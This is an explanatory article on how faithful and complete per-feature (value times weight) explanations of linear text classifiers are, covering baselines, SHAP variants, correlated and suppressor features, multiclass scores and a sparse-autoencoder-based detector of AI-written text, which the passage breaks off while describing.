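# Faithfulness and completeness of per-feature explanations for text classifiers

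## What is a per-feature local explanation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Many classifiers turn the document into a list of numbers called features, multiply each number by a weight learned from labeled examples, and add up the products. The total determines the class. A per-feature local explanation is the list of those products for one document.

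Such a list lets people who did not build the classifier see why it made a particular decision. The formula uses only multiplication and addition, but Rousseeuw (2024) argues in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* that readers cannot easily tell from it which terms have the largest effect, or why the prediction for a particular case is unusually high or low. To see that, they have to put in the values of the case.

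### From document to numbers

The simplest features are word counts. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, every document becomes 20,000 counts, nearly all of them zero, and word order disappears. Raw counts also give a great deal of room to words like "the", which occur everywhere and distinguish nothing. Many systems therefore use TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which boosts a word's count when few documents contain the word. The documentation of scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a widely used Python library for machine learning, gives this default formula:

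tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ( ln[ (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ] + 1 )

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, n is the number of documents in the training collection, and df(t) is the number of those documents that contain t. The documentation gives an example with four short sentences. "This" occurs in all four and gets a multiplier of 1, "document" occurs in three and gets 1.22, and "second" occurs in one and gets 1.92. In the sentence "this document is the second document", "document" occurs twice, so its value is twice its multiplier, or 2.45, while "second" has the value 1.92. By default the program then divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares sum to 1, which reduces these two values to 0.69 and 0.54. This makes long and short documents comparable. It also makes each feature's value depend on the others, because adding a vocabulary word anywhere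 in the document shrinks the values of all the other words.

Other features describe style and ignore subject matter. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) counts letters, 19 punctuation marks, 145 function words (such as "with" and "when"), 324 pairs of adjacent parts of speech and several other grammatical items, and divides each count by the total for its group to get a rate. To compare writers, it converts each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a comparison collection. In the paper's sample of text messages, one writer scores 2.66 on question marks and the other −0.07. The first writer uses no superlatives, such as "wickedest", but still scores −0.41 on them. Zero now means "average" rather than "absent", so an item missing from a text can still raise or lower the classifier's score.

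A feature can also be a concept that a neural network has learned to detect. The arithmetic below is the same for every kind of feature.

### From numbers to a verdict

A linear classifier computes a score z from the feature values x₁ to xₙ:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b, called the bias, come from training and stay fixed afterwards. Each product wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the score of this document, so the score is the bias plus the contributions. In logistic regression, the commonest classifier of this type, the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

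P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that z is called the logit because it equals ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the usual decision threshold, so the sign of the logit determines the predicted class. Contributions add up on the logit scale but not on the probability scale. For example, a contribution of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

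Jurafsky and Martin work through a short film review that calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. They describe the review with six features and make up a weight for each. Multiplying each feature's value by its weight gives the last column, which is the local explanation.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.50 |
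| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
| Bias | | | +0.10 |
| **Logit** | | | **+0.83** |

The probability of "positive" is 0.70. The column also shows more clearly than the formula that the review is classified as positive because of its length. Without length's contribution of +2.93, the logit would be −2.10, a clear "negative".

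### Local and global explanations

The column of weights without the values is a global explanation, because it describes how the classifier treats documents in general. Jurafsky and Martin mention the size of a weight as one guide to what a feature does. But the features rank differently by weight than by contribution. The exclamation mark has the third-largest weight in the table but contributes nothing because the review contains none, while length makes the third-largest contribution despite having the second-smallest weight.

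A linear model supports both readings because its structure is simple. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe a sparse linear model (one with few non-zero weights) as a summation, in which the effect of changing or removing a feature is known in advance. With a deep neural network, you have to run the network again to find out what one change does.

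A philologist studying a disputed letter is unlikely to accept a bare "not by Dante" from a classifier, and will want to check that it relied on style and not on topic. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, tested several kinds of explanation for such readers. They used Latin prose by five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio, mostly from the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and cut it into 2,729 passages of ten sentences. One task was to decide whether two passages have the same author. The features were TF-IDF values of the 1,000 most informative two- and three-letter sequences, and each feature's value for a pair was the absolute difference between the two passages' values. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which computes the same weighted sum as logistic regression and decides by its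 sign. It was right 83.6 percent of the time. A neural network reached 95.7 percent, but its output does not split into per-feature contributions in this way.

The weights made some philological sense. The bias was 2.29, so the classifier would label two passages with no differences "same author", and differences had to outweigh the bias to change that label. The letter pair "ae" had by far the strongest negative weight, −4.79. Setzu and colleagues connect this with some medieval scholars beginning to write "e" where ancient writers had used "ae", so two passages that differ sharply in their use of "ae" probably have different authors. They also tested the ranking by deleting features one at a time, largest absolute weight first. The classifier became useless after very few deletions, much sooner than when they deleted features at random. That is good evidence for the weights as a global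 ranking, but weaker evidence that a handful of features decides each case. With the large negative weights gone and the bias still at 2.29, the classifier was probably predicting "same author" for nearly every pair.

For the local explanation, they multiplied each feature's value by its coefficient, as in the film review table. The results for four pairs of passages disappointed them. Many of the products were zero, and the size of the products for features with negative weights had no clear relation to whether the same author wrote both passages. They concluded that a few features can give a scholar an incomplete, and therefore wrong, picture, and that the scholar needs a way to explore the whole set. But part of the problem was how they chose what to plot. They showed the ten features with the most extreme weights overall, regardless of what those features contributed to the pair in question.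 For example, the sequence "gab" had the highest positive weight, but it contributes nothing for two passages in which it never occurs.

### A running example

Consider an invented detector of AI-written text. It is a logistic regression, and a positive logit means "AI". (Real detectors of this kind exist: Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one whose verdicts come with a list of the features that contributed most.) For one particular essay, the invented detector has the following terms:

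- a bias of −1.0
- five features that contribute +0.9, +0.7, +0.6, +0.5 and +0.4 towards "AI", which makes +3.1
- sixty features that contribute −0.06 each, which makes −3.6

The logit is −1.0 + 3.1 − 3.6 = −1.5. The probability of "AI" is 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 0.18, and the verdict is "human".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and "plausibility" for how convincing the explanation is to people. Neither property guarantees the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that had no part in the prediction,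 and has no cause to suspect this.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right, or checking whether it helps them, also cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the verdicts that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

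Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models called "inherently interpretable", a label often given to linear classifiers, and argue that this label needs testing like any other claim. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. Six years later, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can still assess the faithfulness of explanations of language models only through indirect proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A linear classifier is easier to check, because anyone with the weights and the feature values can redo the sum.

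Some uses, such as forensic work, require more than a faithful explanation. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the features mean something to a human reader and be traceable, so that anyone can find the evidence for each value in the text. The rate of question marks qualifies, but "formality" does not, because reasonable people can disagree about how formal the same page is.

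### Completeness, coverage and comprehensiveness

These three words sound nearly interchangeable, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines additive completeness as the requirement that the contributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline. The baseline is the score of a reference input, such as one with every feature at zero or at its average. In the invented detector, a document with every feature at zero scores −1.0, the bias. The 65 contributions sum to −0.5, which equals the document's score of −1.5 minus the baseline of −1.0. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, impose a similar condition called local accuracy: a constant plus all the contributions must equal the model's output. For a linear model with independent features, they measure each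 feature from its average, so its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). The constant must then be the score of a document with every feature at its average. Their corollary gives the constant as the bias alone, which produces the correct total only in special cases, such as when every feature averages zero.

A correct total does little to guarantee that the individual entries are correct. Dividing the −0.5 equally among the 65 features, at about −0.008 each, would give an additively complete list in which every entry was false.

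Coverage is about the reader: how much of what determined the decision does he or she actually see? The program may compute all 65 contributions and display a few, a practice known as truncation, which lowers coverage without touching the sum. Coverage has no standard formula. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues offer a related ratio for a system that adds a neural network's correction to a similarity score built from readable features. When the verdict is "same author", their "interpretability confidence" is

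(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|)

where s is the readable similarity, between −1 and 1, and r is the correction. The ratio is useful for spotting verdicts that rest mostly on the opaque part, but it is generous to the readable part. If s is 0 and the correction is 0.5, it comes to 0.67. The readable features then get two thirds of the credit for a verdict that, with a threshold of 0, they did nothing to bring about.

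Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's score falls when the features listed in an explanation are removed, so despite its name it measures neither of the things described above. In the film review, setting the number of positive words to zero lowers the logit from 0.83 to −6.67 and the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to about 0.001. An explanation that listed only the positive words would therefore get an excellent comprehensiveness score, even though it omitted the −10 from the negative words, the largest contribution in the table.

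## Does feature value times weight describe a linear classifier exactly?

For the logit, yes. If you set one feature xᵢ to zero and keep all the others fixed, one term drops out of the sum and the rest stay as they were:

logit before − logit after = wᵢxᵢ

In the invented detector, zeroing the feature that contributes +0.9 moves the logit from −1.5 to −2.4. The sum contains no products of features, so this change is the same whatever else is in the document. Zeroing all five positive features lowers the logit by 3.1, whether together or one at a time in any order. These changes are exact, whereas methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate word contributions for nonlinear classifiers.

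However, the result applies to logits, while most readers think in probabilities. It compares a feature's value with zero, which may not be a normal value for that feature. It also describes the effect of changing one feature value, which is not the same as deleting a word from the text.

### Probabilities

The detector gives the essay a 0.18 probability of being AI-written. The table shows how that probability changes when you set each positive feature to zero, leaving the others unchanged.

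| Contribution removed | Logit | Probability of "AI" | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0.182 | |
| +0.9 | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| +0.7 | −2.2 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| +0.6 | −2.1 | 0.109 | 0.073 |
| +0.5 | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| +0.4 | −1.9 | 0.130 | 0.052 |
| All five | −4.6 | 0.010 | 0.172 |

The five separate drops in probability add up to 0.37, twice the original probability. Removing all five features together lowers the probability by only 0.17. The sigmoid function flattens near 0 and 1, so each further removal has less effect than it would have had alone.

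A feature's effect on the probability also depends on the order in which features are added. The +0.9 feature raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.48 when it is added to the bias alone, but only from 0.010 to 0.024 when the sixty small negative features are added first. SHAP deals with this by averaging a feature's effect over all possible orders, as Lundberg and Lee explain. The averages add up to the total change in probability, but each one depends on everything else in the document, so a feature with the same value and weight can get different shares in different essays.

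Odds are a better unit for readers who dislike logits. A contribution of +0.9 multiplies the odds of "AI" by e^0.9, or 2.46, in any document.

### The baseline

Suppose the detector also uses the comma rate, the number of commas per word, with a weight of 40. The essay's rate is 0.05, so the product is 40 × 0.05 = +2.0, which looks like strong evidence for "AI". But the average essay has a rate of 0.06, so this one uses slightly fewer commas than average. Measured from the average, the contribution is 40 × (0.05 − 0.06) = −0.4, which is mild evidence for "human".

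Both figures are correct. The logit would fall by 2.0 if the comma rate fell to zero, and it is 0.4 lower than it would be with an average comma rate. The verdict is the same either way because the difference of 2.4 (the weight times the average rate) is added to the constant, but the explanation changes sign. The average is the better baseline here because an essay without commas is an odd comparison.

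Contributions measured from the average follow Lundberg and Lee's formula for independent features, wᵢ(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), known as linear SHAP. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that the formula also holds for correlated features, provided that you fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, though this condition is contentious.

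Besides zero and the average, Sarpong and Commey list random documents from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase of the sentence in question as possible baselines. With a linear classifier, averaging contributions over many random documents is the same as using the documents' average as the baseline, because the mean of w(x − x′) over reference documents x′ is w(x − the mean of x′). A single chosen document gives a different baseline. For example, relative to a student's earlier essay with a comma rate of 0.03, the new essay's commas contribute +0.8. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report the baseline along with the numbers. The comma example suggests that readers need to see the baseline too.

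The film review's length contributed +2.93, enough to turn a negative verdict into a positive one. But the feature was the logarithm of the length, which is zero for a one-word text, so the review is "positive because of its length" only in comparison with a one-word review. If the average review is about as long as this one, length contributes almost nothing relative to the average, and the +2.93 becomes part of the constant.

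Many stylistic classifiers standardize their features before training, turning them into z-scores. If the comma rate has a standard deviation of 0.02, the essay's z-score is (0.05 − 0.06) / 0.02 = −0.5. To produce the same scores as before, the classifier needs a weight of 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, and the product is still −0.4. So with standardized features, value times weight is the linear SHAP value. This is because standardizing subtracts the average. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting gives 2.5 × 0.8 = +2.0, the original product. Retraining on standardized features will usually produce slightly different weights, because most training procedures penalize large weights, and rescaling changes which weights are large. The contributions also depend on which texts are used to compute the average. If these are newspaper articles, the contributions show how the essay differs from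 newspaper articles.

Once you subtract averages, an absent word contributes minus its weight times its average value, as the missing superlatives did in the text messages. A word with a weight of 3 and an average value of 0.02 therefore contributes −0.06 to the score of every document without it. Sixty such words contribute −3.6, as much as the sixty small features of the invented detector, even though none of these words appear in the text. This doesn't violate Lundberg and Lee's requirement that a feature missing from the input get no credit, because a word with a count of zero still has a value and so isn't missing in their sense.

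Whether an explanation should include absent words depends on its use. A forensic examiner who wants to point to evidence on the page needs a baseline of zero. Someone who asks why an essay scores lower than most needs the average as the baseline, because the lack of some common words may be the reason. The choice of baseline matters most for features that every text has, such as commas, function words and length, and hardly matters for rare words, because their average is close to zero.

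### Changing the text

Deleting a word from a text to see its effect can change other features besides the word's own.

Suppose a document contains only two vocabulary words, which occur three and four times. After the usual length normalization, their values are 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 2 and 1 and no bias, their contributions are 1.2 and 0.8, and the logit is 2.0. Deleting every occurrence of the first word raises the second word's value from 0.8 to 1 and lowers the logit to 1.0. The logit falls by 1.0, less than the first word's contribution of 1.2, because the second word now contributes 0.2 more.

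A word's contribution can even have the opposite sign from the effect of deleting it. If the first word's weight is changed to 0.2, its contribution is +0.12 and the logit is 0.92. Deleting the word raises the logit to 1.0, although the explanation lists it as evidence for the positive class. Features that are rates behave similarly. If a classifier uses each punctuation mark's share of all punctuation, removing the question marks raises the shares of commas and full stops.

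Overlapping features make things worse. Many classifiers count pairs of adjacent words as well as single words. Suppose a review contains "not very good", and the classifier has these weights:

| Feature | Weight | Count before | Count after deleting "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | +0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| "not very" | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| "very good" | +0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The word "very" contributes only +0.1, but deleting it lowers the logit by 2.1 because the deletion also removes two word pairs and creates a new one, "not good". No list of contributions for the original review could have included that pair, because it was not in the review.

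Character sequences overlap even more. In the authorship classifier that Setzu and colleagues built from two- and three-letter sequences, a letter in the middle of a passage belongs to two pairs and three triples, so correcting one letter can remove five occurrences and put five others in their place. Other side effects are trivial. Deleting one positive word from the film review lowers the logit by 2.5, and the slightly shorter length lowers it by another 0.01. (A feature that records only the strongest match in a document may not move at all, if another match is equally strong.)

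The contributions are still correct, but they describe only the step from feature values to logit, and the edit also affects the earlier step from text to feature values. The reliable way to find an edit's effect is to make the edit and rerun the whole classifier, which takes almost no time for a linear model.

### Several classes

A classifier that chooses between several authors has a separate set of weights, and so a separate score, for each author. In the usual extension of logistic regression, known as softmax, the probability of author A is

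P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C))

Adding 5 to all three scores multiplies every term in the softmax by e⁵, which cancels. So neither the scores nor the contributions to them have absolute meaning.

Suppose the word "ergo" occurs once in a disputed letter. Here are its contributions in three versions of the weights:

| Version | Dante | Boccaccio | A third author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | +2.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
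| 2.0 subtracted from each weight | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Weights shifted to sum to zero | +0.33 | +0.83 | −1.17 |

All three versions give identical probabilities for every document, but an explanation of the verdict "Dante" would list "ergo" as strong evidence in the first version, irrelevant in the second and weak evidence in the third. The differences between the authors' weights stay the same: "ergo" favors Boccaccio over Dante by 0.5 and Dante over the third author by 1.5. Training often penalizes squared weights, which selects the version whose weights sum to zero. That makes the numbers reproducible, but "+0.33 for Dante" still doesn't show that the word favors Boccaccio more.

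For a linear softmax classifier, it is better to explain the difference between two classes' scores than to explain the score of one class, which is the usual practice and the one Sarpong and Commey adopt in their notation. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explained the difference for a network with two outputs, using the difference between the two sets of weights as the effective weights. A classifier that chooses among five authors has ten pairs to compare, so someone has to decide which pair matters to the reader. Comparing the highest-scoring author with the runner-up is a sensible default.

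Some systems instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each author, so each score has its own meaning, such as "Dante or not Dante". But if the system picks the author with the highest score, the choice between two authors again depends on the difference between their scores.

### Correlated words

So far the weights have been fixed. But training could often have produced different weights with the same predictions. Consider "Hong" and "Kong" in a classifier of news articles. In nearly every article the two words occur equally often, so only the sum of their weights matters. If that sum should be 2, any of the following will do:

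| Weight of "Hong" | Weight of "Kong" | Effect of one "Hong Kong" | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | −3 | +2 | 8 | 34 |

The training procedure determines how the weight is split between the words. A penalty on squared weights is lowest for an even split. A penalty on absolute weights, as in lasso, is the same for the first three rows, so a slight difference between the words in the training data can determine which one gets all the weight. According to Chen and colleagues, lasso tends to pick a few features out of a correlated group, while elastic net, which combines the two penalties, spreads the weight over the group.

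One reader would thus learn that "Hong" is strong evidence and "Kong" is irrelevant, and another would learn the reverse, for the same article and the same predicted probability. Each explanation is faithful to its own classifier, and the classifiers do differ. In an article about King Kong, the word "Kong" contributes 0, +1, +2 or −3, depending on the classifier. But readers would be mistaken to treat either explanation as a discovery about news articles. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the related point that when a model's components are correlated, there is no unique way to explain the model as a sum of feature effects, even if it is purely additive.

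### Suppressors

A feature can have a large weight even if it doesn't help predict the class by itself. Such a feature is a suppressor, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes as a variable that has no statistical association with the target but is associated with a variable that does. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can predict the disease better if it also uses the patient's age to adjust for that variation.

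The same can happen with text. Suppose that AI-written essays have longer sentences, that scientific essays also have longer sentences whoever wrote them, and that people and AI write about science equally often. On suitable scales,

- sentence length = authorship signal + effect of a scientific subject
- scientific terms = effect of a scientific subject

The best classifier gives sentence length a weight of +1 and scientific terms a weight of −1, because subtracting the second from the first leaves only the authorship signal. A scientific essay by a human might have an authorship signal of −1 and a subject effect of 2. Then sentence length contributes +1, scientific terms contribute −2, and the logit is −1, which correctly classifies the essay as human. A reader who sees "scientific terms: −2" will probably conclude, wrongly in this example, that scientific terms are typical of human writers.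 Suppression like this is one reason a word's contribution can seem to have the wrong sign.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues brought this problem to the attention of brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Brain researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain does something, and Haufe and colleagues worried that a surgeon might decide where to cut based on such a map. In one of their examples, the two classes have averages of +1.5 and −1.5 on feature 1 and the same average on feature 2. Within each class, the variances of features 1 and 2 are 1.02 and 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier gives feature 2 twice the weight of feature 1.

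Feature 2 tends to be low when random variation pushes feature 1 up, so adding it cancels some of the noise. The variance of feature 1 plus twice feature 2 is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, less than half the variance of feature 1 alone, while the distance between the class averages is still 3. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for feature 1 alone to 0.92 for the combination, although feature 2 alone has a correlation of 0.04.

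As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an "activation pattern", which for a single score is proportional to the covariance of each feature with that score. In this example the overall variance of feature 1, including the distance between the classes, is 3.27. Its covariance with the score is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and that of feature 2 is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. So the pattern correctly shows that only feature 1 differs between the classes. Haufe and colleagues add that you can read the weights themselves this way only if the features are uncorrelated. Words that share a subject are correlated, so few text classifiers meet this condition.

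Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested how well common explanation methods avoid giving importance to suppressors. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 64-pixel images and trained logistic regressions on them. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected pixels in the upper left and upper right. They defined a good explanation as one that highlights only the left side. The weights, SHAP and LIME all gave substantial importance to the upper right, even when the classifier was nearly perfect. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME leveled off at around 0.6, while activation patterns came close to 1.

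This is convincing evidence that you cannot infer that a feature is related to the class from its contribution. It is weaker evidence about whether contributions describe the classifier, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class. The weights therefore fail for including pixels that the classifier uses but that are unrelated to the class. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence the model, which for a linear model are those with non-zero weights, from features that depend on the target. In their clearest condition, the distractor was nearly six times as strong as the signal, so the test shows that suppressors can dominate an explanation but not how often they do in real text.

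Activation patterns also have a drawback as explanations of one decision, because they describe the training data as a whole. When Wilming and colleagues looked at explanations of single images, the two best methods, both based on patterns, produced maps that resembled the global pattern but barely resembled the image. Similarly, a student who asks why the detector flagged her essay would learn more about essays in general than about her own.

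Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the weights for a problem with two features, one informative and one a suppressor. If the features have a correlation c within each class and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, that factor is −1.01, so the two weights are almost equal in size. The paper also shows that the kind of deletion test researchers use to measure faithfulness gives the suppressor credit, because removing it increases the classifier's errors. This credit is correct if the goal is to learn what the classifier relies on.

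Suppression is often harmless, but it can be hard to distinguish from a fault. A detector might give weight to the word "homework" because doing so corrects for the style of school essays, or because the AI-written texts in its training data happened to come from homework prompts. In the second case, the detector has learned a shortcut that will fail on other texts. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that feature attributions alone cannot show which is the case. A developer has to check whether the word is associated with the class in the data, and whether accuracy falls on data without that association.

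Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further and argue that data alone are not enough. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. From these numbers one can derive the best possible classifier, which is a logistic regression:

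logit = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

A patient with a glucose level of 125 has a 3 percent probability of diabetes after eating 60 units of carbohydrate, and a 99 percent probability after eating only 10. The negative weight on carbohydrate is essential for an accurate diagnosis, but it doesn't mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. We know this because breakfast raises glucose and does not affect diabetes, but the weights don't contain that information.

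Relating each feature to the class separately would avoid the problem, but Martin and Haufe object that this misses information that features carry only in combination. They instead use a causal diagram to modify Shapley values, so that carbohydrates get no credit. That works for two features whose causes are well understood, but nobody has such a diagram for a classifier with 20,000 word counts.

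### True to the model or true to the data?

These problems have led to a long dispute about Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing each feature over all orders. Computing them requires deciding what the classifier's score is when only some features are known. Chen and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with random values from the data, regardless of the known ones. For a linear classifier, this gives w(x − average). The observational version fills in the unknown features with what you would expect given the known ones.

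The two versions give different results for "Hong Kong". Suppose "Hong" has a weight of 2, "Kong" has a weight of 0, and both words are so rare that their averages are practically zero. For an article that mentions Hong Kong once, the interventional version gives "Hong" +2 and "Kong" 0. In the observational version, an article that contains one word is expected to contain the other, so learning about either word first raises the expected score by 2, and the second word adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each word gets +1. The result is the same for all four rows of the table of weights, so the explanation no longer depends on which word received the weight in training.

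The objection is that "Kong" gets credit although the classifier doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The observational version still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with the features the model did use. That is wrong as a description of what the model computes, but Chen and colleagues say it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers excluded. They concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can reveal this too.

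"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose, and gives an experiment for each side. The first uses a logistic regression trained to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, the features were ranked by one version or the other, and up to ten of them were set to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much more with the interventional ranking. This had to happen for a linear model, because setting a feature to its average lowers the logit by exactly w(x − average), the quantity the interventional version ranks by. The experiment confirms this arithmetic, but it does not show that real applicants would find the explanation helpful, or that they could change one feature without changing others.

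The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, added up their activity with some noise to simulate a response to a drug, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because lasso had given some of their weight to correlated genes. This is a fair test of discovery, since the researchers knew the true answer. But they got similarly good results by training an elastic net and using the simple interventional formula, which took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the world, it may be easier to train a model that spreads weight across correlated features than to correct the explanation afterwards.

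Researchers still disagree about whether to use the interventional or the observational version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version, but argues that the observational one is right for finding out which features carry information. Filling in features at random creates impossible documents, such as articles with "Hong" and no "Kong", and a model's output on those may be of no interest. This objection has less force for a linear classifier than for a neural network, because a linear classifier applies the same formula to every input, however strange. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a version that treats all absent features as independent the clearest. That finding favors showing people the simple formula, but it is not evidence that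 the formula is faithful.

It would be a mistake to think that the observational version solves the problem of suppressors. Return to the scientific essay by a human, with a sentence length of 1, scientific terms of 2 and a logit of −1. Assume that the authorship signal and the subject effect are normally distributed around zero and vary equally. If you learn only about the scientific terms, the expected score stays at 0. If you learn only about the sentence length, it rises to 0.5, since on average half of any excess length is due to authorship. If you know both, it is −1. Averaging over the two orders gives this:

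| Method | Sentence length | Scientific terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value times weight (interventional) | +1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Observational | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

Scientific terms still get three quarters of the credit for the classification, although people and AI use them equally often. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their two-feature problem. Researchers who favor causal methods therefore reject both versions as descriptions of the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) argues that both misrepresent the process that generated the data because they ignore its causal structure.

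Value times weight, with a stated baseline, correctly explains why a linear classifier gave a document its score. It can mislead when people use it to learn about something else, such as another model. For example, some detectors take their features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. The detector's weights show exactly how each feature affects the detector's logit, but not what the same feature does inside the language model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used small linear models to predict how a language model's output would change if they switched such a feature off. Among the cases where switching it off had any effect, the linear models got the direction right only 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 97 percent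 for a method that uses the language model's gradients. One reason is that the linear models used only the last position in the text, so they predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier.

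## What changes when the features are learned concepts with written descriptions?

A word feature such as "ergo" needs no explanation, but a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has only an index number until somebody works out what it responds to. Dugan and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each feature, and built a detector of AI-written text that shows each description next to the feature's contribution to the verdict. The classifier is still linear, so each contribution is the feature's value times its weight. But in an entry like "the word thorough: +0.99", the description can be wrong even when the number is right.

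### How the detector works

The detector starts with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The model splits a document into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers, the activations, rarely mean anything to a person individually, because each one helps to represent many unrelated things. An SAE converts them into a much longer list:

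features = σ(W × activations + c)

Training sets the matrix W and the constants c, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. A second matrix converts the features back into approximate activations, and training penalizes reconstruction errors and active features. A feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero. Dugan and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 features at each of four layers of Gemma, or 65,536 in all.

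A document of 500 tokens has 500 values for every feature. The detector keeps only the largest value for each feature (max pooling), so every document becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, one per feature. Dugan and colleagues then divided each feature by its typical size without subtracting its average, so the baseline for every contribution is zero.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another Google model, wrote the descriptions. For each feature, it received ten snippets in which the feature fired strongly, weakly or not at all, with the relevant tokens marked, and wrote a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, Dugan and colleagues gave it to the same model with 50 snippets and asked how strongly the feature fired in each. The quality score is the rank correlation between the model's guesses and the actual strengths, which is 1 if they put the snippets in the same order and 0 if they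 are unrelated. A filter then drops every feature that scores below a threshold, such as 0.7.

Finally, they trained a logistic regression on the remaining features, with a penalty on absolute weights that sets most weights to exactly zero. They built three versions:

- The base version uses Google's published SAEs for the ordinary Gemma model.
- The adapted version trains those SAEs further on texts from the detection task.
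- The fine-tuned version first trains Gemma itself to detect AI text, then trains the SAEs on the activations of that new model.

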